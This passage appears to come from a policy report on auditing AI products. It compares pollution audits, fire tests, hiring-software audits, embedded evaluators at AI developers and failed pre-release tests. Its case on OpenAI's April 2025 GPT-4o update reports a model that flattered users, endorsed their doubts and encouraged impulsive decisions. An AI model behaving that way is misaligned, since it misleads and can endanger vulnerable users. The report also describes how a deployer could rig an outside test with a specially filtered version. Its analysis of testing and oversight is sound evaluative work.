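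Those costs can be substantial. The EPA Inspector General's evaluation covered 150 units and cost an estimated $489,338, including staff time. That is about $3,300 per unit, for products that mostly sold for far less. Under third-party certification, manufacturers pay for most of the checks instead. In China, manufacturers commonly declare their products' efficiency themselves, after testing in their own laboratories or somebody else's. LBNL (2021), a report from a US national laboratory on China's appliance rules, argues that outside certification and checks could greatly improve compliance there without a heavy administrative burden. The ENERGY STAR record supports that prediction much better for some appliances than for monitors.

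Self-declaration therefore makes most sense when failures are rare and not very harmful, everyone uses the same test, and a well-funded authority buys enough products to catch false claims. Monitors in 2009 met most of these conditions, but the pharmacy's chatbot meets few because a wrong dose can kill, the chain wrote its own test, and no authority routinely checks its answers.

Part of the work would be easier for a chatbot than for a refrigerator, because an inspector could question the chatbot from a web browser, without buying anything or renting a laboratory, and could repeat the questions after every update. The expensive part would be agreeing on the questions and paying pharmacists to mark the answers. A regulator could do that once for all pharmacy chatbots on the market, instead of leaving each chain to write its own test.

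## Whether outside auditors do better

The pharmacy chain could hire an outside firm to test its chatbot rather than run the tests itself. The firm would have no stake in the chatbot, but it would probably want the chain to hire it again. In many industries the audited company picks and pays its auditor, as manufacturers do with EU notified bodies and ENERGY STAR's certifiers. The best evidence of how this affects audit results comes from western India, where researchers changed the arrangement for some factories but not others.

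### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires an audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. On paper the rules are strict. Audit teams need recertification every two years, no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false figures can lose its certification.

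Hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. Factories said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the figures too unreliable to act on, so it reviewed the audits mostly as a formality.

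Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly chose 233 for new rules in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
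2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

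The other 240 factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of factories in both groups. The table shows the results for all pollutants combined, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| | Factory picks and pays the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit, according to back-checks | 44% | 39% |
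| Readings over the legal limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Share of violations missing from the audits | About two-thirds | About one in seven |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The worst results under the old rules were for particulates, the fine dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up figures low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention.

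Some audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more violations under the new ones, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. Some false reporting probably continued under the new rules, where 39% of particulate figures still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

### What more honest audits changed

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). For one common measure of water pollution, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings cuts it to between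 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, but often not by enough to comply. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had penalised about a tenth of the factories by cutting off their water or power. More honest audits of chatbots would probably have less effect if nobody could penalise a chain for a bad result.

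The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. The changes probably depend on one another. If a central fund paid the fees but factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would attract more clients. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay and still invent the readings. There is some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus mattered, since reported pollution rose sharply under the new rules just as the bonus began but didn't rise in the comparison group.

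The main objection is cost. The new fee was about $420 more per factory per year than the usual price, excluding the cost of back-checks. The researchers raised the money for the experiment, so a permanent scheme would need a levy on factories or public funding.

The experiment has two larger limits when applied to the pharmacy. It compared two ways of hiring auditors but had no group of factories that simply declared their own readings, so it doesn't show whether even the usual auditors did better than self-declaration. The back-checks also worked because the auditor and the checker measured the same pollutants, in the same way, against a limit that neither had chosen. If the chain gave its auditor 60 questions about opening hours, a back-check would confirm the score without revealing that the questions didn't test safety.

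### A real fire test of an unrepresentative wall

In June 2017, a fire spread up the exterior of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. Outside laboratories had tested the materials on the tower's walls. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which published its final report in 2024, investigated how the manufacturers had used those tests.

Celotex, which made most of the insulation boards used in the tower's refurbishment, wanted to sell a combustible foam called RS5000 for tall buildings. To support this use, it had a wall containing RS5000 tested in May 2014 at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), an independent laboratory. The test, BS 8414, is a British fire test that involves setting fire to a full-scale section of wall. The wall also contained two sets of fire-resistant boards in critical positions to ensure that it passed, according to Housing Today's *Arconic,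 Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report*. BRE's test report didn't mention the boards, so a builder reading it could have thought the wall had passed without them. The Independent quotes the Inquiry's finding that Celotex carried out the test "with the complicity of BRE".

BRE ran this test, but Celotex designed the wall, which largely determined what the result could show. Even with every temperature measured correctly, the test could provide little evidence of how a wall without the hidden boards would perform.

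Arconic, which made the cladding panels, controlled who learned the results of a test it had commissioned. In December 2014, a French laboratory rated the panels class C when riveted flat and class E when folded into box-like cassettes, on a European fire-performance scale from A1 (best) to F. Housing Today reports that Arconic didn't share these results with the British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products in the UK.

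The pharmacy could shape an outside test in similar ways. It could give the testing firm a version of the chatbot with a stricter filter, or have a pharmacist approve risky answers during the week of the test. The score would then be accurate only for the tested version, not the one customers use. To prevent this, the firm could test the public chatbot on dates the pharmacy doesn't know. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, which gave factories a chance to run their pollution controls properly for a day. The firm's report should also list the model, prompt, filters and human checks used in the test, so that a buyer can compare them with the product on sale.

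Grenfell shows how a client can corrupt an outside test, but not how often this happens, because such tests don't get a public inquiry unless there is a fire. It also shows that oversight of the auditors isn't always enough. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service was already monitoring the laboratories and certifiers involved, and the Inquiry also examined the Service's part in the failure.

### New York's audits of hiring software

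New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bans employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify job candidates (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

The main calculation is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. For the CV sorter that shortlisted 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's ratio would be 24/30, or 0.8. The employer still decides much of the rest, or the law leaves it unspecified.

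| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the law covers the tool | The employer |
| Which auditor to hire | The employer or the tool's vendor |
| Which groups to compare | The city requires sex, race and ethnicity, and the auditor may add others |
| How to examine the tool and interpret the evidence | Largely the auditor |
| What ratio is acceptable | Nobody, because the law sets no pass mark |
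| Whether to keep using a tool with a poor result | The employer, subject to ordinary discrimination law |

The employer's first decision, whether the city's rules cover its tool, matters most. The rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one of several equally weighted factors can conclude that it needs no audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers' discretion over this question as "unfettered" and notes that only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in the law's first six months.

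For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students check 391 employers and found that 18, or fewer than 5%, had posted an audit. Some of the other 373 may not have used an automated hiring tool, some may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, and some may have ignored the law. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, just as the insurer couldn't tell why a pharmacy chain stayed silent.

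The city agency that enforces the law struggled too. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the agency had found one, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The agency had particular difficulty when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a summary from the Comptroller's office reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The review called enforcement "ineffective", in part because of how the agency handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's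 recommendations.

An audit can also follow the rules without showing that a tool works well. A tool that chose candidates at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 in a large enough sample but be useless for hiring. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, studied audits under the law and identified problems with the required data, the groups covered and the metrics. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits, so they have a commercial interest, but they criticise the test their own product runs.

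New York's auditors must be independent; for example, they can't have helped build the tool. But the law lets the client choose and pay the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system, and doesn't provide for routine back-checks of the auditor's figures. The Comptroller looked for missing audits and other breaches, but nobody has published a comparable check of the audits' accuracy, so they could be better or worse than Gujarat's.

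### What outside testers found hard in Singapore

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, launched in February 2025, paired 17 deployers with outside testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* says the pilot aimed to help establish norms and good practice for testing applications already in use. The testers examined the finished products, not the models inside them.

Choosing what to test was difficult because the risks depended on how each product was used, and testers and deployers had to spend time at the start deciding which ones mattered. They also found no suitable set of test questions ready to use, so they had to create realistic and difficult cases with help from both people and AI. The final answers alone often didn't explain a failure, so testers sometimes needed to see the steps in between, such as which documents the product had retrieved. AI graders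 needed human checks here too.

Outside auditors have much the same problems as deployers' own teams. They bring experience of other products, but they start with less knowledge of the one they are testing and depend on the deployer for access to its inner workings. An auditor who can only type questions into a pharmacy's chatbot could show that it gives a wrong dose, but not whether the error came from the leaflet, the search or the model.

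Automation doesn't yet solve the shortage of expertise. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the pilot's organisers found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. More than 100 people took part in testing 17 products, and AI Verify Foundation puts the work at hundreds of hours. A bank may be able to pay for one product's share of that work, but a small company with one chatbot could reasonably object to the expense. Testers could cut the cost by reusing good questions for similar products.

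The pilot's purpose was to develop methods, so it doesn't measure whether outside testers find more faults than a deployer's own staff. The deployers also volunteered, so they probably wanted to know about faults in their products, whereas the owner of a factory that needs an audit to stay open may just want to pass.

That difference could matter as the market grows. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes the pilot's successor, launched in July 2025, which aims to lower barriers to adopting generative AI, inform testing standards and help build a viable market for outside testing. If a law or an insurer later made such tests compulsory, deployers would have a reason to seek the cheapest and most lenient tester. In Gujarat, competition among certified auditors pushed the price of a factory audit below the cost of doing the work.

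### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some model developers now give outsiders much closer access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had much the same access as Anthropic's own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations it would work with: METR, the safety research groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

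These evaluators examine models, training and the developers' own safety tests, but not the chatbots that deployers build. Still, the terms of their work are unusually public, and they show what an outside tester has to negotiate with a client that controls all the evidence. The table compares three arrangements.

| Evaluator | What it can publish | What the company can hold back | What it can say about the limits |
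|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its conclusions, without a company veto | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm what staff said |
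| Transluce at OpenAI | A report under its own editorial control | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

METR's first report under these terms was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR freely gave its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. The report discloses the redactions at the start and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but unlike builders who read BRE's report on the Celotex wall, they know that something is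 missing.

OpenAI's terms are tighter in some respects. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a condition that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from misunderstood remarks, but also gives it some control over evidence that might contradict its official account. The restriction on internal models is stricter. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the public will see results only for released models, while a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

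Limited access also restricts what outside evaluators can report. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who aren't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Talking to employees matters because they can point out problems that an outsider wouldn't think to look for. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

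Limits on auditors' access may already be affecting their results. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's four-month project. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. An inconclusive report would be honest, but readers might mistake it for a pass.

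### Who pays the embedded evaluators

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but did get free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce accepts only computing costs, equipment and workspace from OpenAI. By contrast, Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture for evaluation. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. A pooled fund would resemble the one that paid auditors in Gujarat.

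Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest but leaves others. Each company chose its own evaluators, and OpenAI has to approve the individual staff that Transluce sends. Transluce also expects to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the details aren't settled. An evaluator in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. This doesn't show that any of these groups has softened a finding, and METR's disclosure about the redactions is some evidence of independence. Random assignment would be harder here than in Gujarat, because few organisations have the necessary skills and a developer has a legitimate interest in who sees its most sensitive information.

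The expense also makes this a poor model for ordinary deployers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years if all six worked full-time. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. A pharmacy chain can't pay for anything similar, and if every deployer tried, there wouldn't be enough evaluators.

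A deployer could easily copy the publication terms, however. The pharmacy chain's contract could let the testing firm publish bad results, list the access it requested but didn't get, and send the full report to the insurer. The chain would need to withhold patient data and working attack prompts, but it has far fewer secrets to protect than a company training a new AI model. The insurer could also pick the firm from a list, which would stop the chain from shopping around for a lenient one.

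## AI products whose own tests missed or overstated something

Deployers seldom publish their tests, so a flawed test usually becomes public only when a regulator, journalist or researcher examines the product, or when the company explains what went wrong. The five cases below have detailed public records. Two of the companies, Epic and OpenAI, develop models, but they were testing products before release, much as a deployer does.

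The pharmacy example can illustrate the four types of failure. The test suite could miss a hazard by including no question about crushed tablets. Its inputs could be unrepresentative because staff write every question in tidy sentences that customers never use. The chain could choose a favourable metric by counting errors in whichever way gives the lowest number. It could also ignore a warning by releasing the chatbot despite a pharmacist's objections to its answers.

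| Product | Who tested it before release | Main failure | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado's detector of AI-written text | The students who built the model, but not Workado | Unrepresentative inputs | A regulator's allegation, settled without an admission |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Epic | Unrepresentative inputs and possibly a favourable metric | Published research by outside hospitals |
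| Pieces Technologies' hospital summaries | Pieces | Possibly a favourable metric | A state's allegation, which Pieces denies |
| New York City's MyCity chatbot | Unknown | Slow response to a warning after launch | Journalists' tests, and the mayor's admission of problems |
| OpenAI's April 2025 ChatGPT update | OpenAI | Missing hazard and ignored warning | OpenAI's own account |

### A score earned on research abstracts

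Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, offered a tool that marked sentences that seemed to be written by AI. Its customers were mainly marketers, students and other writers. The company advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against misleading advertising, says in its *Complaint* that Workado neither built the model behind its tool nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had trained the model for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. On their web page, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, Sivesind and Winje (2023) report an accuracy of 98.2% and label the result "in-domain", meaning that the test texts resembled the training texts.

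The students who developed the model also tested it on non-academic text and published the results. Its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. This was the relevant test, but the FTC alleges that Workado advertised the result of a different one. Workado also said its tool could detect writing from systems including Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had used only ChatGPT to generate training text.

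The FTC describes the tool as barely better than a coin toss at catching AI-written marketing text. That comparison is fair for a customer who wants to know whether an AI-written draft will look human, since the tool would wrongly label about 47 in 100 such drafts as human. It is less fair as a description of the tool overall, because a coin toss would also wrongly label half of all human-written texts as AI. If the non-academic test was half human and half AI text, and both figures come from the same run, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human texts. The FTC's announcement calls 53% the accuracy rate, which obscures this difference.

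Even the 74.5% accuracy depends on the mix of human and AI-written texts. If a marketing team submitted nine AI-written drafts for every human one, the same error rates would give an accuracy of about 57%.

The FTC proposed a settlement with Workado in April 2025 and finalized it that August. In the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), Workado neither admits nor denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The company must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence, and notify customers of the settlement. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes nine provisions, none of them a fine. One would require the company to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim.

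A test of just 100 AI-written marketing texts would have shown Workado the problem. A detector that caught 98% of such texts would almost always have flagged at least 95 of them, while one that caught 53% would have flagged about 53.

### A sepsis model at other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

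Epic tested the model at three sites and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

The model did worse when hospitals tested it on their own patients. Wong's 2021 study at the University of Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert level the study used, the model caught 33% of roughly 2,500 sepsis cases and missed about 1,700. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

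The results at Michigan could have been unusually bad. To find out, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) searched for every published outside test of Epic's models and combined the results in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
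| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Readmission to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

The results at all 11 sites in the three sepsis studies fell below Epic's range. Other studies have reported better results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

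Some of the gaps in the table come from differences between patients. For example, two of the three studies of the end-of-life model included only people with cancer. But the third covered more than 215,000 older adults and found 0.82, still well below Epic's 0.89.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests three reasons for the first sepsis model's weak results. The model didn't transfer well between hospitals, which is a problem of unrepresentative inputs. Some tests compared its warnings with labels that weren't based on clinical signs of sepsis. It also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion without warning anyone earlier.

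### The second version and the choice of metric

In 2022 Epic released a new version that addressed these criticisms and let hospitals tune it on their own past patients. Company staff told the researchers in a video meeting that it had scored between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues then tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The new version beat the old one in all four systems.

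Whether the outside results confirm Epic's range depends on how researchers evaluate the model, which scores each patient every 15 minutes. They can judge it once per patient, by whether it raised an alarm at any point before sepsis began, or treat each score as a separate forecast for the next four hours or the rest of the stay.

| Health system | AUROC per patient | Per score, next 4 hours | Per score, rest of stay |
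|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Three of the four systems fall within or above Epic's range when results are counted per patient, but only MetroHealth reaches the bottom of that range when they are counted per score over the rest of the stay. Emory also scores higher than Oregon in the first column but lower in the last. Neither method is dishonest. The per-patient figure suits a hospital that wants to know how many cases the model will catch, while the per-score figure is closer to what a nurse experiences when an alert appears. A vendor that is free to choose will probably prefer the per-patient figure.

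On Epic's advice, the researchers also left out people who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. These were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The exclusion is defensible, because an early-warning tool can do little for someone who is already septic on arrival. But at the study's alert level, the tool catches 60% of the remaining cases, which is only about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis patients.

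False alarms remain common. At that alert level, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues add that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them locally.

Nobody has accused Epic of breaking the law over these figures. They may have been accurate for the sites where it tested. A hospital would be making a mistake if it assumed that results from three other sites applied to its own.

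### How often is "severe"?

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that drafts summaries of a patient's condition for doctors and nurses. A summary that invents a diagnosis could lead to the wrong treatment, so the company tracked what it called a severe hallucination rate. In August 2023 it announced that its software had written more than a million summaries, with a severe hallucination rate below 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023).

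By the time the Texas attorney general investigated, the company was advertising a rate a hundred times lower than the one in the 2023 announcement. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* quotes two claims from its marketing, a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same number. The software may have improved that much, or the company may have changed its definition. The difference could also come from a mistake with a percentage sign, because the announcement's summary gave the rate as "<.001", which equals 0.1%.

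A severe error rate of 1 in 100,000 is very hard to verify. By the rule of three, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If a clinician needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's notes, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Pieces had enough summaries to check, having produced 5.4 million by the time of the settlement. It could have used software to search for errors, but any error the software missed would have lowered the reported rate. The 2023 announcement doesn't explain how the company counted errors or what made one severe.

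The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per summary or per patient. The first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 each. A severe error in 0.1% of summaries would mean up to 1,000 bad summaries, which could affect as many as 1.4% of the patients. Both percentages would be correct, but a hospital might react differently to the second. The announcement also compared its rate with studies in which up to 10% of medical records contained serious factual errors. A whole record contains far more text than one summary, so the comparison favored the software.

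The attorney general's office said its investigation found that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had represented its error rate correctly. It also said the office had misrepresented the settlement in its press release. The 2024 settlement includes no financial penalty and no admission of wrongdoing. It requires the company to explain more clearly how it describes its products' performance, and to tell customers how to use the products and how they could cause harm.

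The true error rate is therefore still unknown, and it could have been as low as Pieces claimed. The case better supports the weaker claim that hospitals were buying a product based on an error rate the seller had defined. Dallas Innovates' *Dallas' Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches 'SmarterNotes' Clinical AI Solution* reports that another company has since bought Pieces and built its note-taking technology into a new product.

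### A city chatbot that didn't know the minimum wage

In October 2023, three months after it began requiring outside audits of hiring software, New York City launched the MyCity chatbot to answer business owners' questions about local rules. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's cloud platform. Allen's *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* reports that the city promised "actionable and trusted information".

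Journalists at The Markup and THE CITY, two nonprofit newsrooms, put questions to New York City's AI chatbot in early 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and it got the minimum wage wrong.

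The public accounts of the case don't describe the city's own tests, so we can't be certain which type of failure came first. The city may never have asked about the minimum wage, or it may have seen a wrong answer and accepted it. The chatbot may also have answered correctly during testing and incorrectly later, since these models vary from one run to the next. The journalists were looking for mistakes, so their results don't show what share of ordinary questions the chatbot got wrong. But the minimum wage is so basic a topic for a business adviser that any reasonable test suite would include it, probably in several wordings.

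Days after the first report, the city had decided to leave the chatbot online (Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, 2024). Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged problems and said the chatbot needed real-world experience to improve (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). The city improved some answers, appeared to restrict which questions the chatbot would answer, and added a notice telling users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice.

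Adams's argument has some merit, since real users do ask questions that testers don't think of, but it better supports a small trial with volunteers than a public service on an official website. The notice also withdrew much of what the city had promised, because a shop owner who can't rely on the chatbot for legal advice has little reason to ask it about the law.

The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. Mamdani was looking for budget cuts and blaming the previous administration for the deficit, so his description is a political judgement and not a test result. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down, and its web page said the "beta test has ended".

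### An update that users liked

OpenAI has far more money and testing experience than most deployers, but it still released a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

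OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed:

1. Automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality.
2. Safety tests looked mostly for harm by malicious users, and also covered high-stakes questions such as those about suicide or health.
3. Experienced staff ran vibe checks on the model.
4. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, and OpenAI compared measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

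The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. No test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems, but their work hadn't become part of the release process.

Using user ratings in both training and testing made things worse. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's training signals, which probably pushed the model towards flattery because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The update then did well in an A/B test that relied partly on the same kind of rating. The pharmacy would have this problem if it rewrote its prompt to earn better customer ratings and then cited those ratings as evidence that the advice was safe.

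Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned with its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive quantitative results over the testers' impressions, and has since called this the wrong decision.

The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they felt uneasy before most releases, their unease was weak evidence. Still, this is a good example of informal testing catching what metrics had missed, and of how little that helps when nobody has decided beforehand what a tester's objection can stop.

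OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A company with fewer users, or one that doesn't monitor them, could have taken much longer to notice the problem.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also planned optional early trials for some updates. These were promises, and the post is the company's own account, with its early view of the causes. But OpenAI had little to gain by inventing a warning that it had ignored, so that part is probably reliable.

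OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. A similar unannounced change to a rented model could leave a deployer relying on test results from the old version.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

These cases are on record because something went wrong, so they can't show how often deployers' tests fail. Five failures among ten products would be far more alarming than five among 100,000. Unrepresentative inputs also don't necessarily cause more trouble than missing hazards just because they appear in more rows of a table.

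The selection also favours products that outsiders can check. Anyone with a web browser could question the MyCity chatbot, and the results that undermined Workado's claim were already online. Testing Epic's model required researchers and thousands of patient records, and several hospitals had both. Recounting Pieces' errors would require confidential notes and many hours of clinicians' time, which may be why the dispute over its figures was never resolved. If a tool used only by a company's own employees wrongly passes its tests, the public may never find out.

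Patel and colleagues come closest to measuring how often a company's own tests overstate performance, because they looked for every outside test of Epic's models, not just those with bad results. Outside results closely matched Epic's figure for two of the six models they compared, fell slightly short for one and clearly short for three. The sample isn't random, since hospitals may have been keener to study models they distrusted, and it covers only one company's predictive software. To estimate how often a deployer's tests give a false pass, someone would have to choose products before knowing the results and retest them all, as the EPA's Inspector General did with monitors and printers.
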